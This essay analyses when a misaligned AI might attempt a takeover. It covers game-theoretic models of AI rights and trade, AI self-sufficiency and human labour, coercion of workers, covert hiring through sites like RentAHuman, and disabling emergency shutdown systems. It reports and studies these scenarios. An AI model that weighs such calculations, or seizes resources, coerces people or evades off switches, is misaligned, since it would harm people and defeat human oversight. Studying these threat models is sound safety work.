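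The arrangement is also fragile, because the right only moves value from one side to the other. AI systems must get more than 1,000 or they will attack, and people must keep more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting them, so the total must exceed 4,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if a surprise attack in the original game were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could satisfy both sides. If people gave up 1,001, they would have only 2,998 left.

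AI systems might also doubt that people would respect the right for long, since respecting it leaves people worse off. People who expected AI systems to become stronger would have a further reason to break their word and attack while they could still win. Political scientists call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens made war inevitable.

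### How repeated trade changes the game

A contract can make both sides better off. Suppose a seller has goods that are worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. Without courts, each does best by taking what the other hands over and giving nothing in return. Neither trusts the other, so there is no sale. If a court will make whoever cheats pay, both do better by keeping the agreement. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each then ends up with 3, compared with 1 if there is no sale.

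A court could enforce small bargains between humans and AI systems, but not a contract not to start a war, because the winner could abolish the court. An AI system might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. Under current law, its owner could forbid the bargain or take the proceeds. Salib and Goldstein therefore add a right to hold property, so that the system can keep what it earns, and a right to sue for injury, so that nobody can get its work for nothing by threatening to destroy it.

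One such bargain is worth far less than a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again and again, whereas an attack ends the game. At 3 a round, trade is worth 5,001 to each side after 1,667 rounds. Salib and Goldstein's second table gives the payoffs when trade continues for at least that long:

| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
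| **AI systems trade** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Attacking is no longer a dominant strategy, because the best response to a partner that trades is now to trade. But the best response to an attack is still to attack, so each side has to trust the other. The more the trade is worth, the less trust they need. Suppose it is worth 6,000 to each side, and an AI system assigns probability $q$ to people attacking. Its expected payoff is $6{,}000(1-q)$ from trading and $5{,}000(1-q)+1{,}000q$ from attacking, so it should trade if $q$ is less than 1/2. If trade is worth only 5,100, it should trade only if $q$ is less than 1/11. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights while AI systems are still weak. People could easily dominate such systems, so sharing the gains would mean giving up something they could have kept, which would make it a convincing sign of good faith.

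The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds required, but it may mean that no number of rounds is enough. If each round is worth $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9994. With one bargain a day, an AI system that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would always prefer a successful surprise attack to trading.

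The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much it has already earned. An AI system that attacked after 1,000 rounds would in effect have to give back the 3,000 it had made from trade. If it could keep that money, only the profits from future trade would give it a reason not to attack. If both sides could foresee the last worthwhile bargain, each would plan to attack after it, and would then want to attack slightly before the other did. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so trade might never begin. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end. A date by which machines would have made all human work worthless could amount to a fixed end.

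Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to humans and AI systems, because neither group in these studies was about to replace the other with machines.

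### What people could sell to a more capable AI

People could sell AI systems land, computers or energy, but each only once. Salib and Goldstein concede that after that, their remedy depends on AI systems still wanting human labour. People may stay better than machines at some tasks for a long time, especially those that require dexterity. Even an AI that was better at everything could gain by hiring people, because of what economists call comparative advantage. The AI can't spend the same time on two tasks, so it may do better to leave the less valuable one to somebody slower.

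Suppose an AI's goal is to find prime numbers and its computing time is limited. It does research 1,000 times as fast as a person and repairs servers ten times as fast, so a repair that takes a person an hour takes six minutes of its computing time. If it trades three minutes of medical research for each repair, it saves three minutes, and the person gets research that would have taken her 50 hours in return for an hour's work. If the AI needs 100 repairs a day, hiring people gives it five more hours a day to look for primes.

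The AI will never give more than six minutes of its work in exchange for a repair, because it could do the job itself in that time. If it learned to do repairs 100 times as fast as a person, it would give at most 36 seconds. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with people generally becomes more valuable as AI systems become more capable, because the systems' time is worth more. That is true if the systems improve mainly at research, but not if they improve just as much at the jobs people do for them.

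For this reason, Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law might bar AI systems from improving at tasks that the systems value but people still do better. This would limit how far AI displaces human workers, to preserve the AI systems' interest in peace. It would also deny people the benefits of having machines do those tasks well.

### The land and energy people use

The example so far includes only computing time, but the woman who repairs the servers also needs food, housing and heating, which take land and energy that the AI could use. Suppose an hour of computing takes one kilowatt-hour of electricity, and she uses the equivalent of 20 kilowatt-hours a day. Her eight repairs in an eight-hour day save the AI 24 minutes of computing time after it has paid her.

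If the AI has plenty of energy but too few chips, it has no use for her 20 kilowatt-hours, so it gains the 24 minutes by trading and loses nothing by leaving her the energy. If it has spare chips but too little energy, her 20 kilowatt-hours would run it for another 20 hours. Taking her energy is then worth 50 times as much as trading with her, and the AI would leave her alone only if it lost the equivalent of more than 19.6 hours of computing a day by taking it. Even enslaving her would be worth less than taking her energy, because her unpaid work would save the AI only 48 minutes. The same applies to land if the field that feeds her could hold solar panels.

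Comparative advantage shows that an AI can gain more by trading with people than by leaving them alone, but not that it would gain more by trading than by taking the resources they need to live. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. But they argue that a more capable AI might build fusion reactors and have enough energy, so that it was short only of chips. People don't need AI chips to live, so trade could continue.

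This could work for a while. But an AI that could build fusion reactors could probably also build chip factories, and it would have reason to keep building whichever it lacked. Once it had enough chips to use all its energy, it would again have a use for the energy people consume. It might still value their work, but unless force took a lot of resources, trade would be worth more than seizure only if that work saved more energy than people used. Under the decision rule, displacement mainly removes a deterrent here, because the land and energy were already worth having.

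### Horses and engines

Economists and bloggers have had a similar argument about wages. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people now do. He points out that workers have received 50–60% of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800. When machines make one product cheaper, people have more money to spend on others, some of which take human work to make. He also argues that unskilled workers' incomes have risen a great deal despite growing competition from people who are better than they are at everything.

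Several readers raised the example of horses, which must also have had a comparative advantage at something when engines arrived, but whose numbers collapsed. In a comment on the essay, Charles Dillon objects that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. He notes that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet even now. Another reader argues that AI labour, even if it isn't free, would make human labour essentially worthless if it were plentiful and cost less than keeping a person alive.

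*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) describes a model by Matthew Barnett that shows how wages might fall this far. In the model, AI systems are perfect substitutes for human workers, so adding AI systems has the same effect as adding people. If the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings, stays the same, each extra worker adds less to output. When workers receive half of all income, the standard formula makes wages proportional to the square root of capital per worker, so a hundredfold increase in workers would cut wages to a tenth. Investment would eventually raise wages again, but perhaps not soon enough for people who live on them. Tabarrok reports that Barnett and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz broadly accept that human labour would keep some value, but think it may be worth less than subsistence.

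Tabarrok replies that AI systems are not perfect substitutes for people. If they were, an AI that could do the work of ten programmers could also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses because they were far better at everything horses did. Unlike horses, farmers can also use tractors to produce more, which is why they still earn a living even though food has become cheap. People who grew rich from engines mostly bought things that horses couldn't provide, but Tabarrok expects the owners of AI to spend much of their new income on services provided by people, such as restaurants and healthcare.

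He concedes that wages could still fall, because AI might make the things people produce so plentiful that their prices drop faster than output rises. In the worst case he describes, robots with human-like intelligence replace many workers without making society much richer.

Tabarrok's argument is strong while machines remain much better at some jobs than at others. But developers are trying to build systems that can do every job, and we can infer little from the past 200 years about what happens if they succeed. As Dillon says, the disagreement is about how capable and cheap AI will become, a question that comparative advantage doesn't settle.

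Tabarrok's point about spending also assumes that people own the AI systems. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems own property, and one that cared only about prime numbers would not spend its income in restaurants. Their remedy depends on human labour staying valuable, but letting AI systems own property could weaken one of the forces that might keep it valuable.

People whose labour was worth too little to live on could still live on rent or dividends if they owned land or shares. But an AI would then have little to gain from them except what they owned.

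### Buying or taking

An AI that wants people's land might still prefer to buy it. Fighting uses up resources, destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, and may end in defeat. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both would be better off with any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. This argument holds even if people's labour is worth nothing. It also applies to almost any goal that takes resources, since an AI can use land it has bought just as well as land it has seized.

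People's share in such a deal depends on how well they would do in a war. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and the AI had a 90% chance of winning, the AI could expect to end up with 72% by fighting, and people could expect 8%. The AI would refuse any deal that left people more than 28%, and they might have to settle for little more than 8%. If the AI was certain to win and the war would destroy only 1%, it would leave people at most 1%. Compromise would still serve the AI's goal at least as well as force, but people might not have enough to live on.

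A shift in power can also prevent a deal. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war now, but people expect the AI's chance to rise to 90% in ten years. People can expect 40% of total resources from fighting now, and between 8% and 28% from a deal later. No court could enforce a promise by the AI not to use its advantage, so people would have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think their remedy avoids this problem because trade creates new wealth, but trade has to create enough. If ten years of peace doubled total resources, a 28% share would be worth 56% of today's total, which is more than people could expect from war, but an 8% share would be worth only 16%.

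Granting AI systems rights could also cause such a shift, because they could spend their earnings on weapons, political influence or making themselves more capable. Salib and Goldstein answer that moderately powerful systems without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights could at worst delay the war. They acknowledge that a delay might mean that people lose a war they could have won earlier. Their answer also depends on the first table. If a misaligned AI would have left people alone, perhaps because it disliked violence or thought an attack too risky, giving it rights would make it more powerful without preventing a war.

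To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems duties along with rights. The systems would have to keep records of how they used computing power, and could not buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. If they broke these rules, they could lose money or the right to trade, which would deter only systems that had something to lose.

People could also make war less attractive to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which people need much less than AI systems do. In the example where the AI has a 90% chance of winning, suppose such a system raised the share of resources that a war would destroy from 20% to 60%. The AI could then expect to get only 36% of the resources by fighting, and might accept a deal that left people as much as 64%.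 But this would work only while people could still operate the system. If AI systems had replaced the staff who guarded and maintained it, those AI systems might be able to disable it before attacking.

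## How many human workers an AI system would still need

An AI system that seized a country today would still need people to keep its computers running. Its chips sit in data centres that take electricity from power stations, and people repair all of these and make new chips when the old ones fail.

### What keeps AI running

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test for when AI systems would no longer need human workers. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She counts the chips, factories, power stations and robots as part of this population, because the AI systems could not keep running without them.

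Just to keep running, the AI systems would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and to repair one another. To grow, they might at first rewrite their own software so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those savings would run out. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power stations. Each step depends on others, since the mine needs diggers, the lithography machines need spare parts, and something has to carry the quartz to the factory.

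An AI system could know how to do all this work and still need people to do it. If the people who run power stations died, for example, it might not get robots there before the grid failed. Cotra doesn't expect this dependence to last long. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work, and that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years.

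How much an AI would lose by doing without people also varies by degree. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they can produce anything at all without people. Machines have not reached adequacy in farming. Tractors and harvesters do most of the heavy work, but without farmers they would stand still and everyone would starve. Machines reach "parity" when removing them would cut output more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. They have reached supremacy in chess, because a computer playing alone now wins more games for the same money than a computer with a human partner.

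Cotra expects AI systems to pass these points in AI research before they do in making chips and electricity. She would not be shocked if they could already make some slow progress in AI research without human help. People who write AI software may therefore lose their leverage before power line repairers do.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra's post says self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the two in the magazine *Asterisk*, he puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

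Lee's doubts come from writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, although he can't think of any major breakthrough they needed. Similarly, Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could tell how long the rest would take. Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot that matches a person to the hundreds of millions that an economy would need.

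Cotra and Lee agree that present humanoid robots are not very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their "brains". If so, better AI could make good use of bodies much like those that factories already produce, and the question would be how many of those bodies existed. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements, and dancing is easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

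He is as worried about repairs as he is about robots' hands. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break down within days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Breakdowns also create work for people. If each robot needed half a day of a technician's time every week, ten million robots would keep a million technicians busy. Robots could solve this problem by repairing one another, but they would first have to learn how.

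Lee expects companies to keep using simpler machines for most of the work and to pay people to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot arm bolted to the floor. If machines did 99% of a job and people did 1%, a company that produced a hundred times as much would need as many workers as before. Extensive automation could therefore leave AI systems almost as dependent on people as they are now.

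The two also disagree about tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on this work, because demand for AI chips exceeds what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply. She adds that a more capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would raise output much, because he assumes that machines already do the routine tasks and that people are there to step in when something breaks.

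Cotra's first answer works only if the training happens while the experts are still working. An AI that seized power before that training would have to rely on her second answer, and make its mistakes on machines it could not easily replace. She also thinks a superintelligent system might avoid robots by designing microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades.

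### Robots in 2026

Both of them said that they would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots work. The number shipped in 2026 favours Cotra's view. Manufacturers shipped about 19,100 in the first half of the year, up from about 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). More than 70% went to industrial and commercial users, up from about half. These counts are rough. TechNode puts shipments by the Chinese company Unitree at about 5,900, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* puts them at more than 7,000.

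TechNode also reports a forecast of 60,000 shipments for 2026 and 500,000 for 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. At that rate, manufacturers would have shipped about 1.1 million robots by the end of 2030 and about 17 million by the end of 2035, roughly when Cotra's ten-year period ends. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running, and Lee agrees. The number of robots could therefore approach the number of workers they would have to replace, if growth continued for five years beyond the forecast, the robots already shipped still worked, and each could do a person's job.

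Humanoid robots can't yet replace human workers. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, says in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) that they are expensive to make, fragile, and dependent on highly structured surroundings. One Beijing cleaning service sends a human cleaner along with its robot, which can fold clothes and change rubbish bags. In *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, Jacobs reports that the manufacturer UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30–50% as productive as a person and hopes to reach 80% by 2027. Somebody has to swap the robot's hands when it changes tasks.

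City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen robots at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory, which load parts into machines and succeed more than 98% of the time. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds for each load, and a skilled worker takes about 15. In a year the robots handled about 60,000 parts, which the worker could have loaded in 250 hours, or about six weeks. The article predicts that humanoid robots will be unable to do welding, painting and wiring for at least another eight years.

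Unfamiliar places are harder for robots than factories are. The American company Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they had not seen before, on tasks such as making beds and folding towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9%. Figure ran the test itself, and a robot that fails at nearly half its household chores could not maintain a power station. But the gap between the two versions supports Cotra's view that better training can make existing robot bodies much more useful.

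### Whether an AI would spare the people it needs

Some people find this dependence reassuring. They argue that an AI that wanted to survive would not kill the people who run its power stations until it had robots to replace them, so people are safe for as long as AI needs them. Cotra accepts the narrower claim that AI systems would destroy themselves too if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient.

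An AI takeover need not kill anyone. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world and keep it while still relying on people for important physical work. AI systems that needed people might still treat them badly. Plantation owners depended entirely on the labour of the people they enslaved, and used force to get it.

An AI might also attack before it had replacements for human workers, if it expected to be able to build them in time. Suppose its chips will last five years and it thinks it can get robots to make new ones within three. It could then do without human chip makers from the first day. It would still need electricity, but a few power stations might be enough if it cut off homes and most factories. If Lee is right about tacit knowledge, this plan would fail, and a cautious AI would wait.

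But waiting has dangers too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would want to stop people from building a rival, and that this might force it to act prematurely. They make this argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about why superintelligent AI would threaten humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that people would be worth keeping for their work. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the same website, they argue that a superintelligence could solve almost any of its problems more efficiently without people. In chess, a person with a computer plays worse than the computer alone, and doctors who use AI to make diagnoses often do worse than the AI does by itself. If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design many kinds of AI that would differ more than people do and use less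 energy.

Cotra calls this supremacy, and AI may well reach it eventually. But chess and diagnosis don't require manual work. A superintelligence could have the best method for repairing a cable but no machine to send up the pole. Until it had one, it would need a person to do the repair, however inefficiently.

The decision rule shows how much this dependence could matter. If a failed takeover is worth nothing to the AI ($F = 0$), it needs a chance of success of at least $C/W$, where $C$ is the value of carrying on under human control and $W$ is the value of a successful takeover. The numbers in this table are invented.

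| Situation | $W$ | $C$ | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would lose human labour it needs | 40 | 60 | no chance is enough |
| AI is self-sufficient | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |
| AI is self-sufficient and has better terms under human control | 90 | 85 | 0.94 |
| AI needs human labour but expects little from human control | 40 | 5 | 0.13 |

In the first row, control would be worth 90 if everyone kept working, but the AI would lose work worth 50. A self-sufficient AI would avoid that loss, so seeking control would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above two in three, even though the AI's goals hadn't changed.

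The change also comes before the AI system is fully self-sufficient. Once the lost work is worth less than 30, $W$ is greater than $C$, and some chance of success will be high enough.

People could respond by offering the AI more, as in the third row, where it would need to be almost certain of winning for a takeover to be worthwhile. Terms worth 40 to the AI are enough to rule out a takeover while it depends on people, but they would have to be worth 90 once it is self-sufficient, when people would also have less to offer.

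The last row shows why an AI's dependence on human workers may not be enough to deter a takeover attempt. A commenter on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guesses that misaligned systems would see almost no value in the best peaceful alternative, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. If continuing without a takeover is worth only 5, an AI that would lose most of the benefit of a takeover still has reason to attempt one with a one-in-seven chance of success.

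### Hiring, persuading and coercing

An AI that was short of labour could pay people, persuade them to help, or force them to work. Economists have studied a similar choice in the history of slavery and serfdom.

Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, tried to explain why Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. The state was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers with land, but land was plentiful and peasants were scarce. A free peasant would work for a landowner only if he earned about as much as he could on a farm of his own, which left the landowner almost nothing. As peasants moved away to better soil in newly conquered territory, landowners competed for those who stayed. Land could support the landowners only if the peasants could not leave, and the government gradually took away their right to do so.

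Domar expected owning people to become pointless when labour was plentiful. If the population grows until a free worker earns barely enough to live on, a slave costs hardly any less.

He admitted that his theory could not explain why serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death made labour scarce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain this with a model in which an employer chooses how much to spend on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusing a job worse for the worker, from armed guards to confiscating her identity papers. A worker who refuses gets what she could earn elsewhere, minus the harm the employer does to her before she escapes. Each extra unit of threatened harm therefore lets the employer cut her pay for successful work by one unit. Because he pays that wage only when she succeeds, the threat saves him more when she works harder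 and succeeds more often.

Scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, so the employer gains more from making them work hard and spends more on guns. But it also gives workers better options elsewhere, which makes them more expensive to drive hard, so the employer settles for less effort and spends less on guns. Coercion increases if the price of the output rises by more than the value of the workers' other options.

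For example, suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 a day and could earn 60 elsewhere. If a shortage of labour raises these figures to 130 and 80, the gap grows from 40 to 50 and coercion becomes more attractive. If it raises them to 130 and 110, the gap shrinks to 20 and coercion becomes less attractive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the Black Death mainly improved outside options in Western Europe. Serfdom spread in Eastern Europe, where towns were few and weak and Western buyers wanted its grain.

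Before a takeover, an AI would struggle to coerce many people, because a technician could work for somebody else or call the police. Even Russian landowners needed the state to keep peasants on the land. The AI would do better to persuade people or hire them, as some AI agents already do for small jobs. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system that hires many people for separate tasks, none of which looks suspicious, until it has its own factories. Cotra expects that AI systems might manipulate or coerce some people into building what the systems need, perhaps in secret.

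After a takeover, the AI might control the police and every other employer, and so decide what the technician could earn elsewhere. Human employers have tried to gain the same advantage. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler studied 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies after slavery ended in 1838. In their model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and jail people who farm small plots without permission, so that plantation work is the best option left. An AI that still needed labour and had removed workers' alternatives would meet both conditions that make coercion worthwhile.

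The kind of work matters too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that coercion suits exhausting, low-skilled work better than work that takes care or special skills. Coerced workers have reason not to learn anything that would make them more useful to their employer, and even to sabotage his equipment. An AI that forced chip engineers to work would have to trust them with machines it couldn't run itself. But Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. He hopes nobody would put up with it, but thinks it could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. If AI systems learn how to do skilled jobs before robots can do the physical work, the work left for humans may be the kind that is easiest to coerce.

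Once machines can do that work too, the shortage of labour ends, and so does the reason to own workers. In Domar's account, peasants then went free, though they stayed poor. But landowners still needed somebody to farm the land, whereas a self-sufficient AI would not need anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people could still try to shut the AI down or build a rival. Engineers who have lost their jobs to machines may have more time to do so. Replacing human workers therefore weakens the reason to control people for their labour and removes one reason to keep them alive, but leaves the reason to control them as a threat.

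### If a few thousand workers were enough

AI systems may go through a period when they need only a few thousand human workers, after they stop depending on tens of millions and before they need none. Cotra thinks this period could matter a great deal for takeover, because an AI might then get by with a small number of people who helped it willingly or because they were forced to.

An AI that needed 20 million human workers would need the cooperation of whole countries. If it needed only 10,000, it could pay each of them a million dollars a year for a total of $10 billion a year, compared with $20 trillion for 20 million workers. Even if only one person in 100,000 was willing to work for an AI that had seized power, that would be about 80,000 people worldwide. A few hundred armed guards might also be able to force 10,000 people to work, whereas forcing 20 million would take a state.

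In the example with invented numbers, the prospect of losing work worth 50 deterred the AI. If it could keep enough workers through the takeover to lose only 10, $W$ would be 80, and a 75% chance of success would be enough. Most of the deterrent would be gone, even though the AI still could not survive without people.

Lee doubts that the number of workers will fall to thousands while AI still needs anyone. Much of the work that is hard to automate is scattered across the world, in mines, forests and crawl spaces, and on telephone poles. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He doesn't know whether the total would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people in it, and track the number as it shrinks.

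The count would be more useful if it also recorded skills. Ten thousand irreplaceable engineers would have a lot of leverage, and would find it easier to organise a strike than 20 million people would. The same number of workers following instructions through an earpiece would have very little leverage, because the AI could replace them.

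## AI agents that hire and direct people

AI agents can already pay people to do things for them in the physical world. On 1 February 2026, Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman. The website, whose home page has read "AI needs your body", lets agents find people, give them jobs and pay them.

### How an agent hires someone

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes a site where AI agents can hire people. Once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search for people by location and hourly rate. It can message one of them directly or post a "bounty", a job with instructions and a price that anyone can apply for. The site holds the payment until the agent accepts the worker's proof that the job is done, typically a photo stamped with the time or place.

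People can also use the site themselves. RentAHuman invites customers on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, to choose a worker or let an agent choose one.

In February 2026, Semafor listed some of the jobs on offer, including counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when supplies were running low.

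### Sign-ups and finished jobs

Far more people have offered to work through RentAHuman than have found work there. Two studies counted the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded those that were public on 20 February. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and removed advertisements and listings that didn't ask anyone to do anything. The table compares their counts with the company's claims.

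| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Number | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | People signed up | 539,000 | The company |
| 20 February | Public listings | 303 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| 20 February | Listings marked as completed | 37 | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| March | People signed up | over 590,000 | Becher |
| March | Jobs completed | over 5,500 | Tani, the co-founder |
| 31 May | Listings that asked for work | 779 | YeckehZaare |
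| Late 2026 | Profiles | over 787,000 | The company |

On the day Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 listings, the home page showed a total of 12,049. One listing can ask hundreds of people to do the same thing, such as follow a social media account, and the 303 listings together had room for exactly 12,049 workers. The total on the home page was therefore probably the number of places for workers, not listings. The figures of more than 11,000 jobs reported in February and March may also have been counts of places.

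By the end of May, customers had cancelled 531 of the 981 listings that YeckehZaare collected. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled, so customers could evidently close a job without hiring anyone. These counts don't support Tani's figure of 5,500, though they don't refute it, since it may include jobs that were no longer public.

Some people got paid, but an Ars Technica journalist earned nothing, according to *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Either Mehta or Deshkumar also tried a job that involved following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid.

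### Whose goals and whose money

RentAHuman's founder, Liteplo, says in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that people who run or use agents, rather than the agents themselves, post most of the listings. One of them, the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler, paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, though Weiler had come up with the idea and offered the money himself.

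Of the 779 listings in YeckehZaare's study, 676 were labelled as posted by a human, 72 as posted by an agent or bot, and 31 as "other". Users or the site choose these labels, and nobody checks them. In February, 99 of the 303 listings came through channels designed for software, and all 99 were labelled "human". A person can use these channels too, so this doesn't prove that agents wrote the listings, but it means that workers can't rely on the label to tell whether they are working for a person. By contrast, almost a third of the listings in May required workers to prove who they were.

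Of the 72 listings with an agent or bot label, 75% were for physical work, compared with 45% of the others. We would expect this if agents hired people mainly to do physical work. However, the labelled listings came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

Who chose a listing's purpose matters more here than who wrote it. An agent that orders beer for a convention is serving the organisers' purpose. Becher describes agents paying from their own digital wallets, but somebody has to fund those wallets, and under current law an agent cannot own the money in them. None of these cases clearly shows an agent hiring someone for a goal its user had not given it. Mehta and Deshkumar looked for agents doing things their users hadn't approved, and found only hints. One account with the name of a coding assistant had posted parts of a larger task, and another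 account had arranged an urgent delivery. The researchers could not rule out that a person was directing either account.

The researchers found much clearer evidence of people misusing the site. About one listing in six broke simple rules they had devised to catch fraud, impersonation and similar abuses. The typical price on the site was $25 per worker, so a malicious person, or a misaligned agent with access to money, could buy help cheaply.

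Displacement could make recruitment easier, because people who had lost their wages would have more reason to accept these jobs. Anyone who refuses a job is already easy to replace, since hundreds of thousands of people are competing for a few hundred listings. But fewer people are available than the number of sign-ups suggests. Three quarters of them joined in the first six weeks, when the site was a novelty, and joining is free. The jobs are also short and simple, and someone who will hold up a sign for $70 may not be able or willing to help an AI system run a power station.

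### A shop with an AI manager

A few experiments have put an agent in charge of staff for months at a time. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent named Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, and told it to make a profit.

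Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It advertised for staff and held about 20 online interviews with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no shop experience, and hired two people.

People kept control of the rest. They signed the lease and helped with permits. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Its researchers read Luna's messages to staff, and a separate program alerts the researchers if Luna breaks its instructions. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the company said in a statement quoted in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

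Luna made many mistakes. It didn't tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their boss would be an AI, and it didn't schedule anyone for opening day. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Luna also posted an employee's salary where colleagues could see it, and messaged staff late at night. One employee, Kaia Rivera, called Luna the most lenient boss she had ever had, but said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things.

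The shop has not made a profit. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that its bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. Entrepreneur says the shop was "down $62,000", apparently mistaking the remaining balance for the loss.

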